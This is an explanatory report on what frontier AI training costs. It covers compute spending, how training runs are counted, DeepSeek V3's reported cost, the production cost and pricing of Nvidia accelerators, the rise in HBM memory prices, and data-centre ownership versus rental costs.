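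The best source on Anthropic's 2026 spending is its prospectus, which lists $8.9 billion in computing and infrastructure expense for the first half of the year, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). The amended version adds $9.9 billion for the third quarter. Dina's *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (2026) reports that the third-quarter expense was 58% of revenue, up from 48% in the second quarter. But the expense covers both research and serving, and Sacra warns against using it to calculate a profit margin on serving.

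Figures from Dylan Patel, founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, give a rough upper limit for the research share. In the interview *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028*, Patel (2026) put the cost of computing at $10 million to $15 million per megawatt and said that Anthropic's revenue had gone as high as $50 million per megawatt. If Anthropic earned that much on all its serving capacity, serving would cost 20% to 30% of revenue, or $3.4 billion to $5.1 billion in the third quarter. That would leave between half and two-thirds of the computing bill for everything else, mainly R&D. The real share is probably lower, because $50 million was a peak and the short-term capacity was expensive.

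Patel and his interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, also discussed a shift of computation from serving back to R&D. One reason might be that AI systems now do some of the research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) proposed that developers publish how they allocate their computation, and gave a sample of the company's own allocation. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reported that in one week of July, about 12% of Anthropic's R&D computation went to AI-led research and about 6% to safety work. An AI agent that designs an experiment uses inference, but Anthropic counts that computation as R&D. These figures divide R&D by purpose, so they don't show how much went into a final training run.

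### Where one run ends and the next begins

The idea of a final run suited the models of 2020 to 2023 fairly well. A developer pretrained a model on text for a few months, used a little more computation to fine-tune it, and released it. Pretraining accounted for almost all the cost, and each major model had its own pretraining run.

OpenAI's reasoning models were among the first to depart from this. Epoch AI presumes that OpenAI made o1-preview, o1, o1-mini, o3-mini and the first version of o3 by applying reinforcement learning to GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. On the middle estimates above, that extra training cost about $2 million in total, while pretraining GPT-4o cost about $35 million. One could put o1's cost at about $1 million, since OpenAI had already paid for the base model, or at over $35 million, since o1 could not exist without it. Both figures are defensible, but adding up the second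 kind for all five models would count the same pretraining several times.

Sharing a base model has since become normal. Sacra describes Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 as the same underlying model with different safeguards, so one training effort produced two products. The base model can also come from another company. Cursor, a coding tool, built its Composer 2.5 on Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese developer Moonshot AI lets anyone download. Cursor's own training bill for Composer would leave out most of the cost of producing the model.

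Reinforcement learning also has no natural end. Pretraining usually stops when the model has gone through the planned data, but a developer can continue reinforcement learning for as long as it has useful tasks and the model keeps improving, and can release a snapshot at any time. Suppose a developer spends $600 million on pretraining and then $100 million a month on reinforcement learning, with releases after two, four and six months. By the third release it has spent $1.2 billion, although no single job cost $1 billion. The third release cost $1.2 billion if one counts everything since the start, $400 million if the three releases share the total equally, and $200 million if one counts only the work since the second release.

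These choices matter more as developers put more computation into reinforcement learning. Epoch AI assumed that training OpenAI's early reasoning models took 1% to 30% as much computation as training their base models. At Grok 4's launch in July 2025, xAI indicated that reinforcement learning had used about as much computation as pretraining. An estimate based only on parameters and tokens would miss about half of such a run's computation, and more than half of its cost because utilisation is lower during reinforcement learning.

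Developers pay for data as well as computation. Reinforcement learning requires tasks with answers that a program can check, and developers buy many of them from specialist suppliers. *SemiAnalysis最新对谈*, Xu's (许) Chinese summary of a discussion among SemiAnalysis staff, reports that a single high-quality software engineering task can sell for more than $10,000 and that the leading developers' data budgets will exceed $10 billion this year. Cottier and colleagues left data purchases out of their development costs. That was reasonable for models trained mostly on text from the web, but it would be a serious omission now.

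### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer funded by the hedge fund High-Flyer, released its V3 model in December 2024. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gave the training cost as $5.576 million and explained clearly what that figure covered. A month later DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3, and many commentators mistook the V3 figure for the price of competing with OpenAI. On January 27, 2025, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value.

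The report gives the chip-hours for each stage of training on Nvidia's H800 and assumes a rental price of $2 per chip-hour:

| Stage | H800-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5.33 million |
| Extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $0.24 million |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 5,000 | $0.01 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.58 million |

The chip-hours are credible. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, of which it uses only 37 billion for any one token. At six operations per active parameter per token, pretraining would take 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Spread over the pretraining hours, that is 3.4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second on each chip, or 35% of the H800's 16-bit peak and 17% of its 8-bit peak. DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic in 8 bits, so the run didn't require implausibly high efficiency. The choice of hourly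 price also matters little, since the total would be between $4.2 million and $8.4 million at $1.50 to $3 per hour.

DeepSeek states in its report that the figure covers only the official training run and excludes earlier research and experiments on the model's design and data. The figure also excludes salaries and, because it is a rental cost, does not reflect what DeepSeek paid for its hardware. The company trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, which would have cost about $80 million at $40,000 each, including servers and networking. V3's fine-tuning data included answers written by an internal version of R1, and the figure excludes the cost of training that model too.

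Critics focused on the missing costs. *DeepSeek Debates* (SemiAnalysis, 2025) estimated that DeepSeek and High-Flyer had access to about 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation and had spent well over $500 million on hardware. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025), Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote that his company had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet for a few tens of millions of dollars, so it was misleading to compare DeepSeek's $6 million with the billions that American companies spend in total. He thought V3 was roughly as good as American models seven to ten months older and cost a good deal less to train, about as one would expect from the usual rate of progress. Amodei was a competitor arguing for tighter controls on chip exports to China, but he was right that the cost of one training run shouldn't be compared with a company's total spending.

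A fair comparison uses rental costs of final runs on both sides. GPT-4 cost $78 million by that measure, 14 times as much as V3. Most of the difference comes from GPT-4 using about six times as many operations. Each operation also cost 2.3 times as much, mainly because OpenAI used older chips. DeepSeek paid about $1.7 million per 10²⁴ FLOP, more than the $1 million estimated for Grok 4. Its real achievement was needing less computation, rather than finding an unusually cheap source of it. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which came out five months before V3 and did worse on most of the benchmarks in DeepSeek's report, cost around $170 million.

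V3 therefore shows that a capable developer can come close to the frontier with a final run costing a few million dollars, once others have shown what is possible. It isn't evidence that the largest runs are getting cheaper, because a developer with a hundred times DeepSeek's budget can use the methods DeepSeek published to train a better model while spending as much as before.

DeepSeek has since reported, in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo et al., 2025), that R1's reinforcement learning took 147,000 H800-hours, or $294,000 at the same $2 per hour. That total includes $202,000 for R1-Zero, an experimental predecessor, and $10,000 for generating fine-tuning data. The 147,000 hours are about 5% of V3's chip-hours, well within the range that Epoch AI assumed for OpenAI's reasoning models. Some news reports repeated the earlier mistake in a more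 extreme form by calling R1 a $294,000 model, which leaves out the $5.6 million base model.

CNBC reported in November 2025 that Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking model had cost $4.6 million to train. The company replied in an online discussion that the number wasn't official, and that the cost was hard to quantify because a major part of it was research and experiments.

MiniMax reported in *MiniMax-M1* (June 2025) that the reinforcement learning for its M1 model took three weeks on 512 H800s, which would have cost $534,700 to rent. According to its prospectus, the company spent $142 million on R&D computing in the first nine months of 2025, about 270 times as much. That sum also paid for pretraining and for MiniMax's video and speech models, so only part of it went to M1.

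## Why do AI accelerators cost so much?

Computing takes up 54% to 62% of the budget at the leading AI companies for which Epoch AI found a breakdown. The price of an accelerator therefore strongly affects what a developer can afford to train, and it is several times what the chip costs to make. Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip released in 2024, costs about $6,400 to produce and sells for $30,000 to $40,000.

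### From silicon wafer to finished chip

Nvidia designs the B200 but owns no chip factory, so TSMC makes the logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic. TSMC builds their circuits on a wafer, a silicon disc 300 mm across, then cuts it up. The B200 needs two dies of about 800 mm² each, close to the largest that TSMC's machines can print. Large dies are expensive because they are more likely to contain a flaw, and a single flaw can ruin a die. Epoch AI estimates that a wafer costs $17,000 and that about 60% of the dies on it work. A wafer fits about 62 dies of this size, so about 37 are usable, at around $460 each.

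Accelerators use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which sits right next to the logic dies. It consists of memory dies, often 8 or 12, stacked and connected vertically, so it supplies data much faster than ordinary memory. With slower memory, the chip would spend more of its time waiting for data. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all HBM. A B200 carries 192 gigabytes of it, which costs about $2,900 at roughly $15 per gigabyte.

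TSMC then joins the logic and memory in a process called CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), which mounts them side by side on a layer with very fine silicon wiring. Ordinary packaging can't fit enough connections between them. Packaging, final assembly and testing take about eight weeks. If a package fails its tests, the dies and memory in it are lost. Epoch AI assumes that between 65% and 95% of packages pass. If 80% pass, TSMC has to start 1.25 packages for each good one, which raises the cost of the dies and memory for each working B200 from $3,800 to $4,750.

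The full bill of materials comes from Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half*. The last item is the total minus the other items.

| Part | Cost | Share |
|---|---|---|
| High-bandwidth memory, 192 GB | $2,900 | 45% |
| Advanced packaging | $1,100 | 17% |
| Dies and memory lost in failed packages | $1,000 | 16% |
| Two logic dies | $900 | 14% |
| Circuit board, power delivery, module assembly and testing | $500 | 8% |
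| Total | $6,400 | 100% |

The processor itself is one of the cheaper parts. The least certain cost is the loss in packaging, which could range from $420 to $1,700. Most of the other figures are also analysts' estimates, because neither TSMC nor the memory makers publish their contract prices.

Nvidia's accounts allow a rough check on the method. In 2025 the company wrote off $1.9 billion of H20s, a weaker chip for the Chinese market, after the US government restricted their export. Companies record unsold stock at production cost, so dividing the write-off by the estimated cost of an H20 gives the number of chips written off. Epoch AI gets 600,000 to 700,000, which matches independent reports. The H20 is older and simpler than the B200, but the agreement suggests the cost estimates aren't far off.

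### Why a 75% margin means a fourfold price

Gross margin is the share of a product's price that remains after production costs. Nvidia reported a gross margin of 74.8% for the quarter that ended in October 2026. Production took up the other 25.2% of revenue, so on average Nvidia sold its products for four times what they cost to make:

price = production cost ÷ (1 − gross margin)

The ratio of a chip's price to its production cost rises steeply at high margins. A chip sells for five times its production cost at an 80% margin and almost seven times at 85%. SemiAnalysis put the margin on the H100 above 85% in 2024. At $35,000, the middle of its price range, a B200 sells for about 5.5 times its production cost, a margin of 82%.

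That is higher than Nvidia's overall margin because the company sells most Blackwell chips inside servers and racks, and it probably earns less on the other parts. This bundling also makes the price of a single chip somewhat hypothetical. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave a figure of $30,000 to $40,000 for a Blackwell GPU but later clarified that prices would vary because Nvidia wouldn't sell just the chip, according to Tom's Hardware.

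Research and development is expensive for a company like Nvidia and isn't included in the bill of materials, but it explains little of the gap. Out of every $100 in Nvidia's sales last quarter, about $25 went on production and $8 on operating expenses, which include research. The remaining $67 was operating profit. Nvidia can charge this much because its customers want more chips than they can get and because rival chips offered worse value even at Nvidia's prices, at least in 2024, according to SemiAnalysis. A company that designs its own accelerator avoids this margin but usually pays a smaller one to a partner such as Broadcom.

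### Memory's growing share of the cost

HBM has taken up more and more of the cost of making AI chips. Epoch AI estimated what Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon spent on the components of their accelerators in each quarter of 2024 and 2025:

| Share of component costs | Early 2024 | Late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | 52% | 63% |
| Packaging | 19% | 15% |
| Logic dies | 14% | 13% |
| Other parts | 15% | 10% |

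Total spending on components rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and memory accounted for about $20 billion of the increase.

To get these shares, Epoch AI multiplied the number of chips of each type by a bill of materials like the one for the B200. It estimated chip numbers partly from company revenue, shifted them back about two months to when the factories used the parts, and added chips that Nvidia and AMD had made but not yet sold. Memory's share is higher than in the B200 table partly because the dataset counts memory lost in failed packages as a memory cost, which puts memory at about 57% of the B200's cost.

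If only the cost of memory is uncertain, memory's share of the total cost was 48–56% in early 2024 and 60–67% in late 2025. If every component's cost is wrong in the least favourable direction, the ranges widen to 42–62% and 54–73%, which overlap. But the share would have stayed flat only if the errors had gone in opposite directions at the two dates. A wrong price per gigabyte would probably have shifted both estimates in the same direction, so we can be more confident that the share rose than in the estimate for either date.

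Most of this rise came from putting more memory on each chip. An H100 has 80 GB of HBM, an H200 has 141, a B200 has 192 and a B300 has 288. As the industry moved to the B300, Nvidia's spending on HBM nearly tripled in a year, from $8.4 billion to $24.3 billion. Higher prices add to that, and most of their effect will come in 2027.

### The 2026 shortage and the contracts for 2027

Memory makers usually set HBM prices once a year. Nvidia opened talks for 2026 in May 2025, when buyers still had more bargaining power and early offers were well below prices at the time, according to *Higher DDR5 Profitability Intensifies Capacity Crowding* (2025) by TrendForce, a Taiwanese market research firm that tracks memory prices. In the second half of 2025, ordinary memory, known as DRAM, became scarce and its price rose sharply. HBM prices rose less because the yearly contracts kept them from following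 the market, according to TrendForce's *Tight DRAM Supply Gives Suppliers Greater Pricing Power in HBM* (2026).

HBM and ordinary DRAM compete for the same factories. Each gigabyte of HBM uses wafers that could have made three to four gigabytes of ordinary DRAM. When ordinary DRAM becomes more profitable, chip designers have to pay more to keep manufacturers making HBM.

HBM prices are expected to catch up in the 2027 contracts. TrendForce expects the average price to rise from $1.67 to $3.70 per gigabit, or from about $13 to $30 per gigabyte (Sean, *TrendForce sees HBM prices up 122% in 2027 as wafers run short*, 2026). Part of the rise reflects a switch to HBM4, a newer and more expensive generation priced at $3 to $5.50 per gigabit. For ordinary DRAM, TrendForce expects prices to rise 5% to 10% in the first quarter of 2027 and no more than 5% in each of the last two quarters (EconoTimes,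 *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter*, 2026). The increase over the whole year comes to between 8% and 31%, far less than for HBM.

At the 2027 price, the memory in a B200 would cost about $5,700, up from $2,900. More expensive memory also makes each failed package more costly, so the whole chip would cost around $9,800 to make, an increase of $3,400. The effect on the selling price depends on how Nvidia responds. If it passed on only the extra cost, a $35,000 chip would become about 10% more expensive. If it kept its margin at 82%, the price would rise by more than half, to about $54,000. If it left the price alone, its margin on the chip would fall to 72%.

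Nvidia expects its margin to fall to between 71% and 72% in the quarter that ends in January 2027, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). That would make production costs per dollar of sales about 13% higher than in the previous quarter. Memory is probably a large part of the reason, though the first months of its new Vera Rubin platform may also have raised costs. Shilov reports in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026) that rising costs have led Nvidia to revise its pricing for the fiscal year that begins in February 2027, so buyers will probably bear some of the increase.

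Large buyers have responded by signing memory contracts for three to five years. AI companies and cloud providers use them to secure supply and control costs, according to Han (2026) in *Memory giants lock in up to 70% of capacity under long-term deals*. The deals also leave less memory for everyone else, which Han (2026), in *HBM prices set to double in 2027*, lists as one reason HBM prices will rise.

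TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) gives the most dramatic forecast. It puts memory of all kinds, including flash storage, at 47% of the large cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027, while total spending grows by half. Spending on everything else, from processors to buildings, would then fall by about 9%. That is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's growing orders to its suppliers, so the 68% may well be too high.

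### Memory is the current bottleneck

The supply of AI chips can grow only as fast as the scarcest component, and which one that is has changed since 2024. Epoch AI estimated how much of the world's supply of each the four big American designers used:

| Component | Late 2024 | Early 2025 | Late 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoWoS packaging | 98% | 99% | 84% |
| High-bandwidth memory | 64% | 85% | 97% |
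| Advanced logic wafers | 7% (whole year) | – | 10% (whole year) |

Packaging held back production in late 2024 and early 2025. TSMC then expanded its CoWoS capacity from fewer than 40,000 wafers a month to about 70,000 within a year, and analysts expect around 100,000 by the end of 2026. Memory supply grew too, but demand from the four designers grew faster. The table understates how scarce memory was in late 2024, because Chinese companies were stockpiling it before American export controls took effect. Samsung alone shipped them an estimated 7 million stacks that December.

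Epoch AI expects memory to remain the bottleneck through 2027. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) mentions reports that major customers have offered to pay for new SK Hynix production lines and the lithography machines in them. Nvidia's commitments to its suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in one quarter of 2026, according to secwatch.observer, though these commitments aren't only for memory.

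Chip designers have also considered putting less memory in each chip. By August 2026 Nvidia was weighing several alternatives to the 12-die stacks it had planned for its Rubin Ultra chip, including 8-die stacks, according to TrendForce's *DRAM Supply to Remain Tight in 2027* (2026). With 8-die stacks, the same supply of memory dies is enough for up to 50% more accelerators. But memory in these stacks costs 10% to 20% more per gigabyte, because every stack needs a base die whatever its height, as Park's (박) *내년 HBM 평균가격 121% 뛴다* (2026) explains. An 8-die stack would therefore be 20% to 27% cheaper than a 12-die stack but hold a third less memory. Developers would have to spread a large model over more chips, which would then spend more time exchanging data.

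Logic wafers have been a milder constraint because AI is still a small part of the market. Apple alone probably uses more of TSMC's newest wafers than all four AI chip designers together. AI chip designers can also outbid other customers. If TSMC doubled its wafer price, a B200 would cost about $1,100 more to make, or 3% of its selling price. Few phone makers could absorb a doubling so easily. Wafers may still become the next bottleneck, since Nvidia's Rubin chips use TSMC's 3-nanometre process, which is also in demand for phones and computers.

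### A more expensive chip can make computation cheaper

The price of Nvidia's flagship accelerator rose sixfold, from $5,700 for the P100 of 2016 to $34,000 for the H100 of 2022. The H100 is about a hundred times as fast, so it gives buyers about seventeen times as much computation per dollar.

A training run of 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days needs 330,000 H100s, which would have cost $11 billion at their release price. The same run on P100s would take about 33 million chips and cost $190 billion, not counting the servers, buildings and electricity for a hundred times as many chips. Training costs have therefore risen because runs use more computation, not because chips became more expensive.

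Few buyers have only the newest chip, so Epoch AI also calculated how much performance the average dollar bought in each quarter, across 24 types of chip. From 2023 to 2025 that amount grew by 49% a year after inflation, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%, a rate that doubles it every 1.7 years. The calculation uses peak speeds and the price of the chip alone. For Google's and Amazon's chips, that price is what the companies pay their suppliers, so the chips look cheaper per operation than they would be to an outside buyer.

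Performance per dollar grew very unevenly. From 2023 to mid-2024 it improved by only 6% a year, because most of the money went on one product, the H100, whose price fell only from $30,000 to $28,000. Blackwell chips then grew from about 20% of spending at the end of 2024 to almost 80% a year later, and performance per dollar roughly doubled each year. The GB200, a Blackwell chip in a larger module, gives about 1.8 times as much performance per dollar as an H100 at its 2025 price, and the later GB300 gives about 2.3 times as much.

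The timing of a purchase therefore matters a lot. A developer that filled a data centre in mid-2024 paid nearly as much per operation as one that had bought a year earlier, and some competitors were soon paying about half that. It couldn't simply replace its chips. Since 2017, leading chips have typically been used to train frontier models until almost four years after their release.

### Is progress getting faster?

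Since the early 2010s, performance per dollar has doubled about every 2.5 years from one chip generation to the next, or grown 32% a year. That rate is below the low end of the interval for 2023 to 2025, so progress seems to have accelerated.

Most of the difference comes from fitting a straight line to a short period with one large jump in it. Between the first quarter of 2023 and the last quarter of 2025, performance per dollar rose about 2.5-fold, compared with the 2.1-fold rise that doubling every 2.5 years would have produced. Growth between the endpoints was about 40% a year, rather than the 49% given by the fitted line, because a line fitted through a step is steeper than one joining the first and last points. The period also began before most buyers had H100s and ended just after most had switched to Blackwell, which is about the most favourable choice of dates. A period ending in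 mid-2024 would have shown almost no progress.

The P100 and the H100 are also an unusually favourable pair to compare. The seventeenfold gain in six years, a doubling every year and a half, includes a one-time improvement from adding tensor cores, which are circuits that multiply small grids of numbers in a single step. The P100 was the last Nvidia flagship without them. Part of the gain also came from using numbers with fewer bits.

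### The gains from shorter numbers

Using fewer bits for each number makes a chip faster because the circuits are smaller and each number needs less memory and takes less time to move. In about a decade, developers went from 32 bits per number to 8 or even 4, which makes a chip roughly four or eight times as fast.

Part of the H100's gain over the P100 comes from using shorter numbers. Epoch AI has a second measure of performance that adjusts for this by multiplying a chip's speed by the number of bits in each number, so a chip that does twice as many operations on numbers half as long scores no higher. By this measure, the GB300 is about 200 times as powerful as the P100 and, judging by its price and performance per dollar, almost four times as powerful as the H100. The H100 is therefore about 53 times as powerful as the P100, compared with a hundred times when every operation counts equally.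 Shorter numbers thus account for a factor of about two in the seventeenfold gain per dollar, and faster circuits and better designs account for the other factor of about nine.

The 49% growth rate uses this second measure, so it doesn't come only from shorter number formats. A developer that moved from 16-bit to 8-bit training in those years, as DeepSeek partly did for V3, gained up to another factor of two.

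There is little left to gain from using fewer bits per number. A 16-bit number can take 65,536 different values, an 8-bit number 256 and a 4-bit number only 16. Halving the 4-bit format twice more would leave a single bit. Training is especially sensitive to the loss of precision because it makes many tiny corrections, and corrections smaller than the gap between neighbouring values disappear in rounding. Epoch AI thinks developers had captured most of the easy gains by 2025.

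Further progress will have to come mainly from chip design and denser circuits, while memory is becoming more expensive. For a chip like the B200, the 2027 memory price would cancel about four months of progress at the long-run rate if Nvidia passed on only its extra costs, and about a year and a half if it raised the chip's price enough to keep the same percentage margin.

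## What do the data centre and electricity add?

Accelerators need servers around them, a network between them, and a building with power and cooling. In May 2026 Epoch AI modelled the cost of a typical American site owned by a large cloud company and filled with Nvidia GB200 systems. The site has one gigawatt of capacity for computing equipment, and costs $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to operate. Spreading the construction cost over the working life of each part brings the total to $8.5 billion a year, of which servers account for 60%.

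### What the $38 billion buys

Servers are the largest item, at about $21 billion, including Nvidia's margin on the chips. In a GB200 system, 72 GPUs share one rack, a cabinet a little over two metres tall. Chips this close together can exchange data quickly, but the rack draws more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as one in an ordinary data centre, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. The network connecting the racks costs roughly another $5 billion.

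The remaining $12 billion pays for the building, the land and the utility works, such as the substations that lower the grid's voltage to a usable level. Racks this dense need liquid cooling because fans and air conditioning can't remove heat fast enough. Coolant flows through metal plates mounted on the chips and passes its heat to water, and chillers outside the building cool the water. Liquid cooling adds 7% to 10% to construction costs in the model.

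*How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025), an Investing.com article on an analysis by the brokerage Bernstein, attributes about 6% of a site's cost to generators and turbines, 5% to transformers, 4% to cooling and 4% to backup batteries. Cooling comes to about $1.4 billion of Bernstein's $35 billion total. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* estimates that a 400-megawatt American site costs about $4 billion to build, or $10 billion per gigawatt, which is close to Epoch AI's figure.

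### From a purchase price to a yearly cost

To charge a run only for the time it uses the site, one first needs a yearly cost. Epoch AI gets it by multiplying the purchase price by a capital recovery factor:

factor = r(1 + r)ⁿ ÷ ((1 + r)ⁿ − 1)

Here n is the life of the equipment in years and r is the cost of capital, the yearly return that lenders and shareholders require. The formula gives the equal yearly payment that repays the price over n years, with interest on the unpaid balance. Banks use the same formula for fixed-rate mortgages.

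Epoch AI's factor for servers and network is 0.24. A 9% cost of capital and a life of five and a half years would give that figure (1.09^5.5 is 1.606, and 0.09 × 1.606 ÷ 0.606 is 0.24). Without interest the factor would be 0.18, so the cost of capital adds about a third. The factor for the building is 0.13, which corresponds to a life of about 14 years at the same rate.

The table applies these factors to the whole site. The smaller items are approximate because they follow from the model's totals.

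| Item | Purchase | Per year | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servers | $21 billion | $5.1 billion | $1.26 billion |
| Network | $5 billion | $1.1 billion | $0.27 billion |
| Building, land and utility works | $12 billion | $1.4 billion | $0.35 billion |
| Electricity | – | $0.6 billion | $0.15 billion |
| Maintenance, staff, taxes and water | – | $0.3 billion | $0.07 billion |
| Total | $38 billion | $8.5 billion | $2.1 billion |

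*AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) reports that borrowing costs for AI companies are rising. If the cost of capital rose from 9% to 12%, this site would cost about $0.8 billion more a year, which is more than its annual electricity bill.

### How long do accelerators stay useful?

The model is even more sensitive to the life of the hardware. Epoch AI puts the site's yearly cost at about $13 billion if the computing equipment lasts three years and $7 billion if it lasts seven. A 9% cost of capital reproduces both figures and fills in the years between:

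| Life of servers and network | Site cost per year | 90-day run |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $12.5 billion | $3.1 billion |
| 4 years | $10.3 billion | $2.5 billion |
| 5.5 years | $8.5 billion | $2.1 billion |
| 6 years | $8.1 billion | $2.0 billion |
| 7 years | $7.4 billion | $1.8 billion |

Companies that own such hardware disagree about how many years to spread its cost over. CoreWeave and Nebius both rent out GPUs, but CoreWeave uses six years and Nebius four, as Bizety's *GPU Depreciation* explains. At this site, the choice would change the yearly cost by more than $2 billion. Amazon extended the accounting life of its servers from three years to four in January 2020, and the three largest cloud companies later moved to six, according to SiliconANGLE's *Resetting GPU depreciation*. Accounting lives affect reported profits, but they are only management's forecast of how long the machines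 will earn money.

Sceptics think six years is far too long. DSHR's Blog (2025) compares accelerators with Bitcoin mining machines, which had an economic life of about 16 months although their owners depreciated them over five years. At 16 months, the one-gigawatt site would cost nearly $24 billion a year. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) describes how a chip can become worthless while it still works. Newer chips do more per watt, which pushes down the price of the output. Once an old chip's output sells for less than the cost of powering and cooling the chip, the owner does best to switch it off.

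An H100 is nowhere near that point. Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 implies about 1.26 kilowatt-hours per chip-hour, which costs 11 cents at the model's electricity price. In late November 2026, four years after the chip's release, an H100 rented for $2.95 an hour, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). The rent would have to fall by 96% before it no longer covered the electricity. The Bitcoin comparison is also limited because miners compete for a fixed reward, so each better machine takes income from the older ones, whereas demand for AI computing can grow as supply does.

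Princeton CITP proposed rental prices as a test, since they should reflect any strong demand for older chips. Prices at the time supported the sceptics, as one-year contracts for H100s had fallen to $1.70 per chip-hour in October 2025. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports that they had risen to $2.35 by March 2026, even though the much faster Blackwell chips were arriving in large numbers. Some customers renewed contracts for two- or three-year-old H100s at the original price, and some committed to them until 2028. SemiAnalysis helps arrange such rentals, but it also surveys more than a hundred buyers and sellers for its price index.

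Other evidence points the same way, though it comes from companies with an interest in the answer. MBI Deep Dives' *The Shape of Compute Curve* quotes a cloud company executive who says GPUs are still in use after being fully depreciated. *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* (September 2026), by Ornn, a firm that publishes computing prices, attributes some of the demand for older GPUs to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The cheapest suitable open-weight model completes a task for about a fifth of the cost of a comparable closed model.

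A six-year chip life therefore looks reasonable for now, but only because computing is scarce. A glut would lower rents and shorten the useful life of every chip. An electricity shortage could also shorten it. At late-November rents, Blackwell chips earned roughly 20% to 70% more per unit of power than H100s, so a cloud company that can't get a bigger grid connection might replace working H100s with Blackwells.

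The capital recovery formula also assigns the same cost to every year, although chips lose value fastest when they are new, which is when developers tend to train their largest models on them. If the cost of servers and network instead followed the 32% yearly depreciation that Cottier and colleagues used, it would come to about $2.1 billion for a 90-day run on a new site, up from $1.5 billion, and the whole run would cost about $2.6 billion.

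### Ninety days on the whole site

A training run that occupied the site for 90 days would cost $8.5 billion × 90 ÷ 365, or about $2.1 billion. The cost per chip-hour depends on how many chips a gigawatt can support. Each GPU in a GB200 system draws up to 1,200 watts. Epoch AI multiplies that by 1.53 for the rest of the server and by 1.14 for switches and other computing equipment, which gives about 2,090 watts per chip. One gigawatt can therefore support about 478,000 chips. SemiAnalysis gives almost the same ratio for the newer GB300, at 48,000 chips per 100 megawatts.

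Those chips provide 4.2 billion chip-hours a year, so each hour costs the owner about $2.03. A three-year life would raise that to about $3, and a seven-year life would lower it to about $1.80. The $2.03 figure is close to the $2 rental price used earlier for an H100, but a GB200 chip is about two and a half times as fast, so the owner pays about 80 cents an hour per H100-equivalent.

At 35% utilisation of the 16-bit peak, the run would perform about 3.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, more than six times as many as Grok 4's. It would cost about $0.65 million per 10²⁴ FLOP, against $1 million for Grok 4. These figures apply only if the site does other useful work for the rest of the year. If it sat idle for a month before the run while engineers prepared, the developer would spend about another $0.7 billion.

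### Why renting costs so much more

Rents in late 2026 were several times the owner's cost. EconoTimes puts the B200, the same generation of chip as the GB200, at $9.52 per hour on 28 November. *Бульбашка ШІ тримається упевнено* (Сизов, 2026) gives two other indices for early December: $8.92 from Ornn, up from $6.38 three months earlier, and $6.62 from SemiAnalysis, up from $5.52. The cheapest GB200 listed on GPUTable's *Live Cloud GPU Prices* cost $6.22 in September.

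These indices are noisy. EconoTimes puts the H200 at $6.88, more than twice the price of an H100, although the two chips have the same processor and differ mainly in memory. The H200's price had risen almost 15% in a week. But even the lowest B200 index is more than three times the owner's $2.03.

Profit and financing explain a small part of the gap. SemiAnalysis reports that specialist cloud companies usually earn a yearly return in the teens on large projects. A company that wanted 15% and had to recover its hardware costs within a five-year contract would have to charge about $2.50 per chip-hour at this site. If it could rent out the chips only 80% of the time, it would have to charge a little over $3.

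Most of the rest is what customers pay for a short commitment during a shortage. AI developers usually rent in bulk for four or five years, and the hourly market is mostly leftover capacity. Stock Alarm's *What Is One Megawatt of AI Worth?* treats the $10 million to $15 million per megawatt that Dylan Patel mentioned in August as a yearly rent covering both chips and building. That megawatt includes cooling and other overheads, so with 1.4 megawatts of total power for each megawatt of computing equipment, the rent works out at $3.30 to $5.00 per GB200-hour.

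| Arrangement | Price per chip-hour | 90-day run on 478,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Owning the site | $2.03 | $2.1 billion |
| Renting in bulk | $3.30–5.00 | $3.4–5.2 billion |
| Renting at short notice | $6.62–9.52 | $6.8–9.8 billion |

No one could rent half a million chips at short notice, so the last total is hypothetical. Still, the table shows how much the price of a run now depends on when and how the developer obtained its chips. For Grok 4, renting and owning cost about the same.

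The short-term rents are too high to last in a competitive market. CFi.CN's *AI核心指标尚未亮红灯 GPU租赁需求韧性超预期* (2026) reports that a cloud company can recover the cost of its chips in about nine months. That fits the one-gigawatt model, where servers and network cost about $54,000 per chip, which equals just over eight months of rent at $8.92 an hour.

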